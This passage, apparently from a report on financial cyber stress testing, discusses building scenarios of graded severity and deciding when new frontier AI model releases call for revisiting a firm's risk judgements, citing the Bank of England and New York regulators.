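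Using several scenarios of graded severity makes any single judgement of plausibility matter less. The Bank of England's 2024 test moved from a suspected attack to a confirmed one and then a longer one, so a firm that found the last stage far-fetched could still learn from the first two. In the standard scenario-planning method that Derbyshire and colleagues studied, participants pick the two most uncertain and important factors, take an extreme outcome in each direction for both, and write a story for each of the four combinations. This gives a good spread of futures, but the method doesn't grade the stories by severity, so a stress tester would have to do that. If the scenarios are simply mild, medium and severe, busy readers may treat the middle one as a forecast.

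Finally, a judgement about AI needs to be revisited as models improve. Bailey told MPs that more powerful models replace the leading ones after only two or three months, so a scenario that a firm reviews once a year could be four or more generations out of date by the next review. Rewriting it for every release makes little sense, since many releases will change nothing that matters to recovery. Guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services, described by Crisanto and colleagues, offers a more workable approach. It lists extra measures for firms to consider when the threat is heightened, including when the release of a frontier model materially changes cyber risk. Someone still has to decide which releases qualify, but this is much easier if the firm has already written down what would change its judgement.
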